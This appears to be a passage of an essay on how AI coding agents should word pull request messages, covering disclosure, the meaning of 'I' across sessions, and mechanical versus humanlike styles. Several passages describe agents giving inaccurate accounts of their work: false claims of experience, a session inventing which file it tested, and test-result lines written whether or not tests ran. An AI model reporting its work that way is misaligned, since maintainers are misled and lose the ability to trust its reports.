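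A label at the top of the first message satisfies the rule about identification, but not necessarily the rule about design. Walsh compares the design rule to a Californian law that allows toy guns in public only if they are clear or brightly coloured. A toy can still be shaped like a gun, as long as nobody is likely to mistake it for a real one. By that standard, "sorry" and "I think" are acceptable in a message with an obvious label, but a photograph of a woman called Maria K. makes anyone who misses the label more likely to mistake the agent for a person.

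Walsh's example of bad behaviour is a conversation with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Asked whether it was human, Siri replied, "I'm an assistant. That's all that matters." Walsh objects that Siri dodged the question and never identified itself, not that it chatted. He does write that he would like to know whether a person or a computer wrote a text, because it would probably affect his emotional engagement with it, but a label would provide that information.

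Dennett made a more alarming case in The Atlantic in 2023, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He called AI systems that pass for real people "counterfeit people" and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along. He compared them to counterfeit money, which does harm because people accept it as real. He proposed a kind of watermark that devices would detect and warn people about. In another passage, reproduced in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), he endorsed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's demand that AI disclose that it is an AI. A clearly labeled agent isn't counterfeit in this sense, however friendly it sounds.

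Dennett's 2019 essay raises an objection that disclosure doesn't answer. He called "humanoid embellishments" false advertising, "something to condemn, not applaud". He worried that cute human touches lead people to overestimate a machine's understanding and trust it too much, which can happen even when they know it is a machine.

The experiments give this worry mixed support. In an earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 1,100 people in ten countries, 75 percent rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious, although they knew it was a chatbot and its instructions barred it from claiming to be human. So knowing that a machine is writing doesn't settle what people believe about it. But fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness when they explained in their own words what had seemed human, so the survey question may have prompted many of those ratings. Dennett's objection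 also requires a humanlike style to raise ratings of consciousness, intelligence or competence, and in the later experiment it didn't raise them significantly.

Agents have also changed since Dennett wrote. He was thinking of systems like IBM's Watson, which won a television quiz but was poor at conversation. "I ran the tests and fixed the failure" would have been an embellishment coming from Watson, but an agent in 2026 can say it truthfully. It would still be false advertising if the agent hadn't run the tests.

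### Which features survive the label

These arguments support a simple test for anything an agent writes. The test is whether a reader who has seen the label and believes it would still get a false belief from the text, or one that nobody has good grounds for.

| Feature of human voice | Survives disclosure? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable prose | Yes | The facts in it have to be true. |
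| First person | Yes, for things the agent did | "I added a test" is easy to check, though what "I" refers to is less clear. |
| Feelings and courtesies | Partly | "Thanks" and a brief "sorry" are conventions. "I was mortified" claims a feeling that the reader has no way to check. |
| Claims of experience | No, unless the event happened | "I reproduced the crash" can be true, but "I hit this at work" is not. |
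| Human persona | Mostly not | A name can be harmless, but a portrait, a life story or a fake lunch break contradicts the label. |

The persona fails for a different reason from the false claims. According to the encyclopedia, someone who wears a police uniform without being an officer tells no lie, because they make no statement, but they may well deceive people. Maria K.'s portrait can deceive in the same way. Careful readers will work out the truth from a label beside it, but hurried ones may notice only the face. Once the operator has decided to disclose the agent, a robot icon would serve any honest purpose the portrait could.

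A polite promise can still fail the test. Whether it passes depends on the agent's setup, as with lechynte's promise not to send reminders. "I'll check back on Friday" passes only if the operator has scheduled the check.

Dana's agent does fairly well. Its "sorry" is an ordinary courtesy, and "I think this one handles empty files" is acceptable, though a test result would be more useful. The undisclosed message from the same grid, "I ran into this at work and thought I'd send a fix", would still be misleading even if it began with "I'm an AI agent".

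## What does "I" mean when an agent writes it?

Suppose the maintainer of the charting program tries the fix and finds that the program still crashes on a file with a header row but no data. Dana Reyes's agent, which posts from her account, opens such a file, gets the same crash and replies, "I tested this and I'll fix it tomorrow." The maintainer knows from the description that an agent is writing, but "I" could still refer to the language model, the session that produced the reply, the account, or Dana.

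A session is one run of the agent, from when somebody starts it until the software shuts it down. Say this one runs on Monday and ends soon after posting. On Tuesday Dana starts another session, which uses a newer model and makes the fix. The maintainer gets everything the reply promised, but whether the reply was true depends on what "I" meant:

| "I" refers to | "I tested this" | "I'll fix it tomorrow" | Who is responsible |
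|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Loosely true | False, because a different model made the fix | The company that trained it |
| Monday's session | True | False, because it ended on Monday | Nobody, once it has ended |
| The account | True | True | Whoever controls the account |
| Dana | False, because she didn't run the test | True only in the sense that she started the agent | Dana |

The first answer is only loosely true, because the model generated a command and other software ran the test. The same model was also producing text in many other conversations that Monday, so if "I" means the model, then "I" tested many other people's programs too.

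Both halves are clearly true only if "I" means the account, and an account can't take responsibility for anything. A maintainer who sees Dana's name beside the comment may well take "I" to mean Dana, which makes the first half false. If the agent had its own bot account, the maintainer would more likely imagine a single agent that will still exist on Tuesday.

### One word, several referents

Philosophers have drawn up similar lists of what "I" could refer to. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, considers the trained model, the running process, all the copies running at once, a single copy, and one conversation. He thinks it's a mistake to look for a single correct answer, because the best answer can change with the context. If a chatbot writes that a conversation will help it improve, "I" has to mean something beyond that conversation, since any improvement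 would come from later training. But if a user complains about a remark from another chat window, the chatbot can reasonably deny making it, using "I" to mean only the current conversation.

By this standard, "I" changes meaning partway through a sentence like "I tested this, and I'll fix it tomorrow." The first "I" can refer to just the session that ran the test, but the second has to refer to something that will still exist tomorrow. People do this too. A football fan can say "we won in 1966 and we'll win again" without expecting the same players to do it. But a maintainer might delay a release to wait for the agent's fix, whereas nobody makes plans based on the fan's prediction.

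Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the question reasonably interesting but thinks it leads to a dead end. That may be true in philosophy, but Chalmers's answer is useful to a maintainer because an agent can keep a promise made in an earlier session only if some record of it reaches the later one.

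### A later session with no memory of the first

Suppose instead that Dana starts nothing on Tuesday. On Thursday the maintainer asks, "Which file did you test this with?" The question automatically starts a new session under Dana's account, with no memory of Monday's. An agent built on OpenClaw would reread its memory files first, but they would help only if Monday's session had written down the file's name.

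The new session can find Monday's reply in the thread but may not treat it as its own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested what models treat as their own. Chat software gives a model its conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the model, the user or the system (the operator's standing instructions). The researchers put identical text under each label and asked the model who had written it. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, attributed the text to itself with a probability of 0.77 under the model's label and at most 0.07 under any other. Only seven of the 25 models recognised messages with their own label in the main test, and it made no difference whether they had really written the text.

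Li and colleagues also edited the internal states of six models. Removing the internal mark that set "own" messages apart largely stopped the models from claiming them. Adding the mark to a user's message made the models more likely to claim that message, though the size of this effect varied a lot.

Monday's reply will probably reach Thursday's session as part of a web page or a tool's output, without the label that marks the model's own messages. Even a model that can recognise its messages might then treat the reply as somebody else's. If the software did add the label, the model might treat the reply as its own even if Dana had typed it. The experiment used short conversations, not pull request threads, so this goes a little beyond its results, but it's a good reason not to rely on an agent's "I" to connect one session with another.

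The worst outcome is that Thursday's session answers "I used `sales.csv`" because that sounds likely. This would be a false claim of experience, even though an earlier session did run a test. The session should instead write, "Monday's comment reports a test but doesn't name the file. I'll run it again now." A colleague who took over Dana's work would do much the same.

In *What "I" Means, Technically*, the blogger anotherpanacea proposes a more general remedy. A "commitment ledger" would store a system's claims and promises so that users can hold it to them later, and a "handoff trigger" would pass serious problems to an accountable person. A pull request can already do a simple version of this. If Dana agreed, Dana's agent could add "Fix crash on header-only files (Dana, Tuesday)" to a checklist in the description, where the maintainer and any later session could read it.

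### Shneiderman, Munger and Mitchell

Ben Shneiderman, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, has objected to humanlike computers for more than thirty years. In a January 1993 column in IEEE Software, he argued that calling computers "intelligent" limits or even eliminates human responsibility. He collected headlines such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry" because he thought they shifted blame from the people running the machine to the machine itself.

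That column is about the word "intelligent", not the pronoun. But *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), an inventory of ways to make AI text less humanlike, credits him with also advising against "I" in 1993, the year he published *A nonanthropomorphic style guide*.

In 2023 Shneiderman applied the argument to ChatGPT, which had refused a request with "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." In *On AI Anthropomorphism* he suggested writing instead that GPT-4 "has been designed by OpenAI so that it does not respond" to such requests. He thought this would clarify who is responsible and avoid a deceptive use of the first person.

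Shneiderman is right to worry about responsibility, but his version both removes "I" and names OpenAI, and it is clearer mainly because it names OpenAI. "I can't help with that, because OpenAI designed me not to" would make responsibility just as clear while keeping the pronoun. "This system can't help with that" drops the pronoun but doesn't name anyone responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* criticises third-person wording on similar grounds, since writing that a system "decided" leaves responsibility more ambiguous than writing that a company configured, tested and deployed it.

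The rewording also works better for a refusal than for a bug fix, because OpenAI decided what ChatGPT should refuse, but Anthropic didn't decide that Dana's agent should overlook files with only a header row. The maintainer needs to know who is running the agent as well as who built it.

In *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns*, Kevin Munger (2023) proposed making it illegal for language models to call themselves "I" or to refer to themselves and humans as "we". He argued that people who experience a model as another person are "emotionally defrauded", because they overestimate how much human intention is behind the text. He wanted machine text to be as easy to recognize as a page of Google results, perhaps by using deliberately stilted grammar.

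Munger admitted that his ban might not be technically feasible, but thought a law would give companies a good reason to find out. Miller's seven style rules removed nearly all the humanlike markers from Claude's programming answers, which suggests that companies could mostly comply. Jacques Distler, a reader of Munger's post, said that the ban would be trivial to implement, but that there were better ways to identify text from ChatGPT.

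For pull requests, Distler's second point is the stronger objection to banning "I", because many programmers already leave the word out. A ban would identify agents only if they also had to use the stilted grammar, and an explicit label would be easier to read.

A third critic, Margaret Mitchell, is chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hill's *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use ‘I’?* (2025), a New York Times article, reports that she agrees with Shneiderman, but it quotes her on a slightly different point, that AI has the most promise when it focuses on specific tasks and doesn't try to be "an everything machine". An agent that fixes bugs fits that advice fairly well, whatever pronoun it uses.

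### The case for "I"

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads work on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told Hill that "I" is just how anything that speaks refers to itself. Anthropic benefits commercially if people enjoy talking to Claude, but her point about grammar is sound. In a thread with several people and agents, "I ran the test" means that whoever or whatever wrote the comment also ran the test, while "Claude Code ran the test" could refer to another contributor's copy.

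The philosopher John Perry gave the classic example of what "I" adds. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. If he had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess without doing anything about it. He needed the thought "I am making a mess" to stop and fix his bag. In an essay that applies the example to chatbots, anotherpanacea argues that a chatbot's "I" similarly gives a conversation a speaker whom others can question and correct, without implying consciousness. But anotherpanacea concedes, much as Dennett argued about robots' promises, that this speaker has nothing to lose, and leaves accountability to people and institutions outside the chat.

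Other defenders think critics are objecting to the wrong thing. Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist who has long warned about machines that seem human, told Hill that the problem is systems designed to perform empathy, not the word "I". Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) call first-person pronouns "relatively innocuous" compared with claims of feelings or experiences in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Most of the team works for Google DeepMind, which builds chatbots.

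Askell also worries about making Claude too much like a tool, because tools don't object to bad ideas. "Your spanner's never like, 'This shouldn't be built,'" she said. Maintainers would want an agent to object before it deletes a user's files, but it can object clearly without an "I" by writing "This change would delete users' files."

The substitutes for "I" are often awkward. When Cooperman (2026), in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, challenged ChatGPT on its use of "I", ChatGPT offered "This language model cannot answer that" as the alternative to "I don't know". Cooperman, who wants chatbots to stop using "I", replied that they could often drop the subject and write "Try another approach". This works well for advice, where it doesn't matter who gives it. When an agent reports something it did, "Tested with an empty file" is just as short, but if the comment is posted from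 Dana's account, readers can't tell whether she or the agent ran the test. "I tested this" is equally ambiguous unless the comment is labeled.

Cooperman also thinks the first person is reserved for conscious speakers with memories and a continuing identity. But in a comment labelled as an agent's, "I ran the test and it failed" means only that the agent ran the test and the test failed.

### Experiments on the pronoun

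Ibrahim and colleagues ran 960 simulated conversations with each of four models from 2024 and found first-person pronouns in more than half of every model's messages. Of the 14 humanlike behaviours they measured, only validating the user's feelings was also that common in all four. The conversations covered friendship, life coaching, careers and general planning, often with prompts designed to draw out humanlike answers, so an agent reporting on a bug fix may use "I" at a different rate.

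*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of the pronoun's effect. In it, 2,165 American adults asked a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Half got answers that began "Here's what I found", and the other half got answers that began "Here's what the system found". The rest of each answer was identical. Some participants also heard a computer voice read the answers aloud.

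After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness and five qualities, such as realism and awareness, that together gave a score for how humanlike it seemed.

"I" had no detectable effect on the humanlike score or on overall trustworthiness, but it did affect ratings on two topics. Participants rated medication answers with "I" as more accurate and less risky, and career answers with "I" as less accurate and riskier. The researchers speculate that "I" made the medication answers sound like they came from an expert and the career answers sound like somebody's opinion. The voice had a clearer effect, raising the humanlike score and the accuracy ratings.

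Cohn and colleagues still advise designers to consider alternatives to "I", but a result from one topic out of five is weak support for that advice. But they changed only one short phrase, which was the same at the start of every answer, and they suggest that participants may have learned to ignore it. An agent that uses "I" throughout a long review thread could have a larger effect.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, again compared "I" with "the system" in an experiment with 1,530 adults from four generations. The pronoun had no overall effects, but the voice again made the system seem more humanlike and more accurate.

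Changing the whole writing style does have a small effect. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight versions of a financial-advice chatbot that differed in photo, name and writing style. Style had the largest influence on how humanlike people found the chatbot, but all the design differences together explained only 1.6 percent of the variation in those ratings.

Designers could try many other ways to make text less humanlike, but they have little evidence about which ones work. Cheng and colleagues collected ideas from earlier research and from 350 people they asked to rewrite AI output to seem less human. Participants removed opinions, friendly phrases and claims of physical experience as well as "I". Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five had tested whether the changes worked. The researchers also point out that one phrase can seem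 human in several ways, since "I'm sorry" suggests emotion and empathy as well as a self. An agent that changed it to "Sorry about that!" would remove the "I" but still seem to express emotion and empathy.

The chat experiments may not apply to code review, because a maintainer who reads "I'll fix it tomorrow" needs to know what "I" refers to so they can follow up with the right person or agent if the fix doesn't come. A reader doesn't need to know this when a chatbot writes "Here's what I found" above a list of a drug's side effects. The 2024 experiment covered trust, accuracy and risk but not who was responsible, so it doesn't test Shneiderman's main objection.

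Research on agents' pull requests has examined topics other than pronouns. Rahman and colleagues describe one study that sorted 19,450 review comments into 12 recurring themes, and another that examined how the features of pull request descriptions relate to whether the requests are merged. A useful pronoun experiment would show reviewers the same reply with different grammatical subjects and ask them who ran the test, who will make the fix and whom they would contact if the fix never arrived.

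### Four ways to rewrite the sentence

Until somebody runs that experiment, an operator can still compare what each wording tells the maintainer.

| Rewrite | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: "This was tested and will be fixed tomorrow." | It makes no claim about a self. | The maintainer can't tell who ran the test or who will make the fix. |
| "This agent": "This agent tested this and will fix it tomorrow." | It discloses the agent again, even to someone reading by email. | It sounds stiff, and "this agent" could still mean Monday's session or whatever runs on Tuesday. |
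| Product name: "Claude Code tested this and will fix it tomorrow." | The maintainer learns which tool ran the test. | Many people run Claude Code, and the promise could seem to come from Anthropic. |
| Operator named: "Dana Reyes's agent tested this, and Dana will fix it tomorrow." | The maintainer has a person to ask on Wednesday. | It's longer, and it's false if Dana hasn't agreed. |

Of these alternatives to "I", the passive is the worst for a maintainer. It avoids the word Shneiderman objects to, but it also removes any hint of who is responsible, and his objection was about responsibility. "This agent" and the product name are useful when the comment has no other label, but neither makes the promise more reliable.

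Naming Dana helps only with the second half of the sentence. If nobody asked her first, the maintainer will blame her for missing a deadline she never heard of.

An agent can use different subjects for finished work and planned work. In a labelled comment, it could write, "I opened a header-only file and got the same crash (log linked). Dana has scheduled a run for Tuesday to fix it." "I" then covers only what this session did, and Dana is responsible for what happens after it ends. If she hasn't scheduled anything, the agent should write, "I got the same crash. Nobody has scheduled a fix yet."

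## Would plainly mechanical messages serve maintainers better?

Dana Reyes's agent could avoid most of the trouble with "I" by sending a short list of labelled facts instead of conversational messages. Maintainers have received such lists from simpler bots for years.

### Dependabot

The most familiar of these bots is GitHub's Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies, the outside libraries it relies on. If the charting program uses version 2.4.0 of a spreadsheet library and version 2.4.1 comes out, Dependabot opens a pull request that updates the version number.

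People are unlikely to mistake Dependabot for a person. According to GitHub's *Managing pull requests for dependency updates*, it posts from a bot account called dependabot and adds a "dependencies" label by default. Its pull requests list the library, the old version and the new version in a fixed layout. Pull requests for security updates also include release notes, changelog entries and commit details, according to GitHub's *Dependabot pull requests*.

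Maintainers can answer Dependabot with fixed commands. GitHub's *Dependabot pull request comment commands* includes `@dependabot rebase`, which reapplies the change to the project's latest code, and `@dependabot ignore this major version`, which closes the pull request and prevents any more for that major version. Dependabot acknowledges a command with a thumbs-up. In January, GitHub (2026) retired the commands for merging, closing and reopening because its own buttons do the same jobs.

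Plainly mechanical messages work well for routine updates. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) examined 502,752 Dependabot pull requests in 1,823 projects. Maintainers merged about 70 percent, half of those within roughly four hours. The sample probably overstates Dependabot's success, because it includes only projects that had merged at least ten of its pull requests. But in a survey of 131 developers, 85 percent also agreed that they respond quickly when they can merge an update safely.

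One of those developers almost never looked at Dependabot's pull requests, because the project's tests checked them and nearly all merged automatically. So the format succeeds partly because people rarely have to read it. The question with every version update is whether the program still works with the new version, and tests can usually show that. The charting fix depends on what the program should show when a spreadsheet is empty, which tests can't settle.

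### Noise from impersonal bots

Bots as a group have fared worse than Dependabot did in that sample. *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?* (Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues, 2021) compared 20.6 million GitHub pull requests from 2019 and early 2020, a third of them from bots. It found that 37 percent of the bots' pull requests were merged, compared with 73 percent of people's. A human response took 12.3 hours on average for bots' pull requests and 13 minutes for people's, though the times varied so much that the researchers call the practical difference small.

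The comparison can't show that the dull messages were to blame, because most of the bots' pull requests updated dependencies, while people sent all sorts of changes. Bots also close their own pull requests. When He and colleagues examined ten Dependabot pull requests that had closed without a merge, they found that Dependabot itself had closed nine, because a newer version had come out or somebody had done the update by hand.

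*Don't Disturb Me* (Wessel, Wiese and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of 21 maintainers, contributors and bot developers, provides better evidence of what annoys people. Twelve complained of noise from bots that posted too often, wrote too much or did things nobody had asked for. One described dense messages with "big graphics" interrupting a conversation between people, and another missed important human comments among the automated ones. An impersonal style doesn't prevent any of this. Orthographic Pedant, a bot that searched GitHub for typos, sent corrections nobody had asked for, and a plainer message would not have made it more welcome.

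The same interviews include some reasons to avoid a human voice. One person found "thanks" from a bot less sincere, and maintainers described the burden of checking whether a notification came from a person or a bot. In one example, a developer gets a notification a few minutes after leaving a page and goes back expecting a question from a person, but finds an automated welcome.

### What labelled facts do well

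A fixed layout saves the most time when a maintainer has many pull requests to sort. If "Tests" is always the third line, the maintainer can compare thirty pull requests by reading that line in each. Friendly paragraphs may contain the same facts, but the maintainer has to search each one to find them.

The layout also makes missing evidence easier to see. Readers will probably notice "Tests:" with nothing after it, but they can easily miss that a pleasant paragraph never mentions testing. Maintainers have good reason to look for such gaps in agents' work. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that 3.7 percent of merged pull requests from agents needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3 percent of those from people. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests.

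Pull request templates give human contributors a similar structure. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) cites research that links templates to fewer duplicate pull requests and shorter reviews. The templates may not be the cause, because projects that use them tend to be popular and active.

Labelled facts also create no social debt, since a maintainer who reads "Tests: 214 passed" doesn't have to thank anyone or soften a refusal.

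### How people write back to agents

Many reviewers already write to agents mechanically. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compares reviews in repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people. Commands to an agent made up 25.92 percent of human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 1.63 percent on people's pull requests.

The researchers found these commands by searching for an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix" or "run", as in "@coderabbit fix lint failure". They checked 800 classified comments by hand and found that 96.5 percent had been classified correctly. But CodeRabbit reviews code, so some of the commands went to a reviewing bot rather than to the agent that wrote the change. Reviewers may also have had little choice, since Copilot revises its work only when somebody mentions it by name. The finding shows that people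 are willing to give agents orders, but not that they want answers in the same style.

Commands did not replace ordinary review either. About two thirds of the human comments on agents' pull requests were not commands to an agent or instructions to other automated tools. These comments ranged from criticism of a design to "thanks", and an agent that could process only commands would have missed them.

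People also seem a little calmer with agents. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort review comments on 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects into six emotions or "neutral". Neutral was the most common result for both agents' and people's work, but comments on agents' work scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

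The same researchers found that agents duplicated more existing code than people did in one project, crewAI, with an average redundancy score of 0.29 against 0.15. They suggest that plausible code makes reviewers less careful. That may be right, but they measured emotions across many projects and duplication in only one, so the results don't show that reviewers were content with duplicated code. The emotion model was also trained on general English, so it could easily misclassify a phrase like "kill the dead process". The study didn't compare friendly messages with impersonal ones, so it can't show that a human voice kept reviewers calm.

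### "Dry patches"

A bot can also write too little. Early patches from Repairnator, the repair bot that posed as Luc Esape, had a generic title such as "Fix failing build" and a short message written by a person. In *Explainable Software Bot Contributions*, Monperrus (2019) calls these "dry patches" because they didn't name the bug or explain what they would do to the program, and writes that developers often ignore or reject them. The paper gives no figures, but the Saskatchewan survey also found that vague descriptions put reviewers off.

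Monperrus wants bots to send each patch with an explanation and an example of how the patch changes the program's behaviour. For the charting fix, the example could be "Empty file: crash before, empty chart after." A patch sent alone lacks this information, and a friendly greeting wouldn't supply it. Neither the explanation nor the example needs a human voice, and Monperrus even allows the explanation to be in controlled language, a restricted form of English with fixed words and grammar that is close to mechanical output.

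The same paper argues that bots should have names and characters, some very polite and others as blunt as Torvalds, because a likeable character makes developers more welcoming and forgiving. This is much less convincing, since the project is worse off if maintainers accept a bad patch because they like the bot.

Research on human contributors supports the argument for explanation. Pirouzkhah and colleagues analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects and surveyed 64 developers. The developers valued a statement of purpose and an explanation of the code, because these preserve the reasons for a change. But the best predictor of a merge was a line about what kind of feedback the author wanted, which would fit easily into a form, for example "Feedback wanted: should an empty file show a warning?" The pull requests date from 2019 or earlier, and the link with merging may exist only because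 contributors who know what to ask write better code.

Labels work badly when a question calls for an argument. A maintainer who asks why a fix is in one place and not another wants to know what would go wrong if it were elsewhere, which is hard to explain without words like "because" and "if". Sending only code is worse. For example, a maintainer closed two of the Delft pull requests because questions had led to new code but no answers.

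### Structure and speed in 33,596 pull requests

The largest study of agents' descriptions seems to favour a structured format, but its measures are rough. Watanabe and colleagues measured length in characters, counted headings, list items, code blocks, emoji and polite phrases per 1,000 characters, and compared each agent's averages with those of the whole sample. The polite phrases include "regards", for example, so "with regards to the parser" would presumably count as polite.

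| Agent | How its descriptions stood out | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Plain paragraphs, polite phrases | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emoji | 59.0% | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Devin | Standard title format, few headings or lists | 53.8% | 8 hours 55 minutes |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13 hours |

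Codex wrote the most structured descriptions, and reviews of its pull requests were by far the fastest, with a median of one minute. That is too short for a stranger to have read the description and reviewed the code. Codex opens pull requests from developers' own accounts, so many of these developers were probably accepting work they had just asked for. Codex also made smaller changes. Cursor had the second-fastest reviews with hardly any headings or lists in its descriptions, which is hard to explain if structure makes reviews fast.

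Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may come from the type of task, the projects' habits or the quality of the code. Their study compares only five agents, which differ in many ways besides their prose. Cursor's polite phrases are also weak evidence that courtesy helps, since its pull requests drew the highest share of negative comments.

### A complete form with false entries

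Dependabot's version numbers are reliable because ordinary software copies them from the project's files. An agent's "Tests: 214 passed" may look just as reliable, but a language model can write that line whether or not the tests ran.

Codex's pull request descriptions are neatly laid out, but that doesn't guarantee they are complete or informative. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found serious mismatches between description and code in only 0.8 percent of Codex's pull requests. But among the mismatched Codex descriptions that the researchers classified by hand, about 42 percent left out significant changes and 40 percent contained placeholder or boilerplate text. A model that has to complete every field may fill some of them with uninformative text.

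The study recommends some quick checks, such as whether the pull request contains any changes and whether the description is too short for the amount of code. The second check could wrongly flag a good mechanical message. The researchers admit that their own score may penalise short but accurate descriptions.

An operator can make the form more trustworthy by having the software that runs the tests write the "Tests" line. But even a genuine figure isn't always useful. Dependabot can show a compatibility score, the percentage of test runs that passed in projects making the same update. In a study by He and colleagues, these scores were available too rarely to reassure developers.

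A mechanical format doesn't disclose that the writer is an agent either. Readers recognize Dependabot by its account, so an agent that copies only the layout of Dependabot's messages still hasn't identified itself.

### Three messages in three styles

The charting fix can show where each style works. In this version, `read_rows()` and the program's import command use the same parser, the code that turns a file into rows. Every message begins with the label "AI agent for Dana Reyes:", which the tables omit. The reading times assume 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult.

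The agent first has to write a description:

| Style | Description | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice | "Hi there! I noticed the program was crashing on empty spreadsheets, which must be so frustrating for your users. It turns out the chart code expected at least one row, so I've made `read_rows()` return an empty list instead. All 214 tests are passing. I'm really happy with how this turned out, and I hope it helps!" | 14 seconds |
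| Mechanical | "Problem: crash on empty file. Change: `read_rows()` returns an empty list. Tests: 214 passed. Not tested: files with only a header row. Human review: none." | 6 seconds |
| Plain prose | "The program crashed on an empty spreadsheet because the chart code expected at least one row. `read_rows()` now returns an empty list, so the program draws an empty chart. All 214 tests pass, but none covers a file with only a header row. No person has reviewed the code." | 12 seconds |

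The message in a human voice takes longest to read and leaves out the two facts a reviewer most needs, that nobody has reviewed the code and that header-only files are untested. The program still crashed on those files when the maintainer tried the fix. A friendly message could include both facts, but its format doesn't prompt the agent to add them. "I noticed" is also untrue, because a user reported the crash.

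The mechanical version is best here. It leaves out the cause of the crash, which the plain version explains, but adding "Cause: chart code expects at least one row" would take only two more seconds. For a larger change, where the reviewer must understand how several parts fit together, the plain version would be worth the extra time.

The maintainer then asks, "Why not fix this in the parser?"

| Style | Answer | Reading time |
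|---|---|---|
| Human voice | "Great question! I actually went back and forth on this one. The import command uses the parser too, and it relies on that error to catch failed downloads, so I was worried about breaking it. I'm more than happy to move the fix if you'd prefer, though!" | 12 seconds |
| Mechanical | "Parser fix: rejected. Reason: import command affected." | 2 seconds |
| Plain prose | "The import command uses the same parser and relies on its error to detect failed downloads. If the parser accepted empty files, the command would import a failed download as an empty table. Changing `read_rows()` affects only charts." | 10 seconds |

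The mechanical answer takes two seconds to read but wastes time overall, because the maintainer then has to ask how the import command is affected and wait for another reply. The answer in a human voice gives the reason, but surrounds it with a story of indecision that nobody can check. It also cheerfully offers to move the fix, which makes the reason sound weaker than it is, since moving the fix would break the import command.

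Plain prose is clearly better for this question. It takes slightly less time to read than the chatty answer, and the maintainer can see exactly what would go wrong. A maintainer who knows that the import command no longer works that way can correct the agent in one line.

Two weeks pass without a reply, and the agent considers a reminder:

| Style | Follow-up | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice | "Hi again! Just checking in on this one. I know how busy you must be, and I really appreciate everything you do for this project. Is there anything I can do to help move it along?" | 9 seconds |
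| Mechanical | "Status: open 14 days. Tests: passing. Needed: review." | 2 seconds |
| Plain prose | "This pull request has been open for two weeks. The tests still pass, and the change still applies to the latest code." | 6 seconds |

The maintainer learns nothing from any of these messages, because GitHub already shows the date and the test results on the pull request. The reading times also understate the disruption, since each message sends a notification that interrupts the maintainer. The message in the human voice is the worst of the three because it ends with a question, which puts some pressure on the maintainer to reply.

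### When to send no follow-up

The agent should send none of those reminders. Silence doesn't always mean the maintainer has forgotten. *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020) describes a bot that proposed tidier code to a team of student developers for 41 days. The team accepted ten of its 14 pull requests, and the other four were still open at the end. The reviewers said they had left some open on purpose, as reminders to themselves.

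There is a reasonable argument for chasing reviewers. Wyrich and colleagues report that members of that team said people got their changes reviewed by repeatedly asking colleagues, which the bot couldn't do. Few members felt responsible for the bot's pull requests, some of which waited a week or more.

But people who keep asking use up time and some goodwill, so most do it only when the change matters to them. An agent can send reminders to hundreds of projects with almost no effort. If 20 pull requests a day to punkpeye's list went unanswered and each led to one reminder two weeks later, punkpeye would soon get 20 reminders a day on top of the new pull requests.

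An agent should therefore write again only if it has news that could change what the maintainer does, or if the maintainer asked for a reminder. "Do not merge: this change crashes on files with only a header row" is worth an interruption. If somebody else has already fixed the crash, the agent can close its own pull request with a one-line explanation, much as Dependabot withdraws an outdated update. News that the tests still pass belongs in the status display, where one developer interviewed by Wessel and colleagues wanted bots to put such information.

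Once a maintainer has refused the change or asked the agent to stop, the agent shouldn't follow up. If Dana needs the fix for her own work, she can write to the maintainer herself and explain why. Otherwise the agent could copy Dependabot, which stops rebasing a pull request that hasn't been merged after 30 days. The pull request stays open, so the maintainer can still come back to it.
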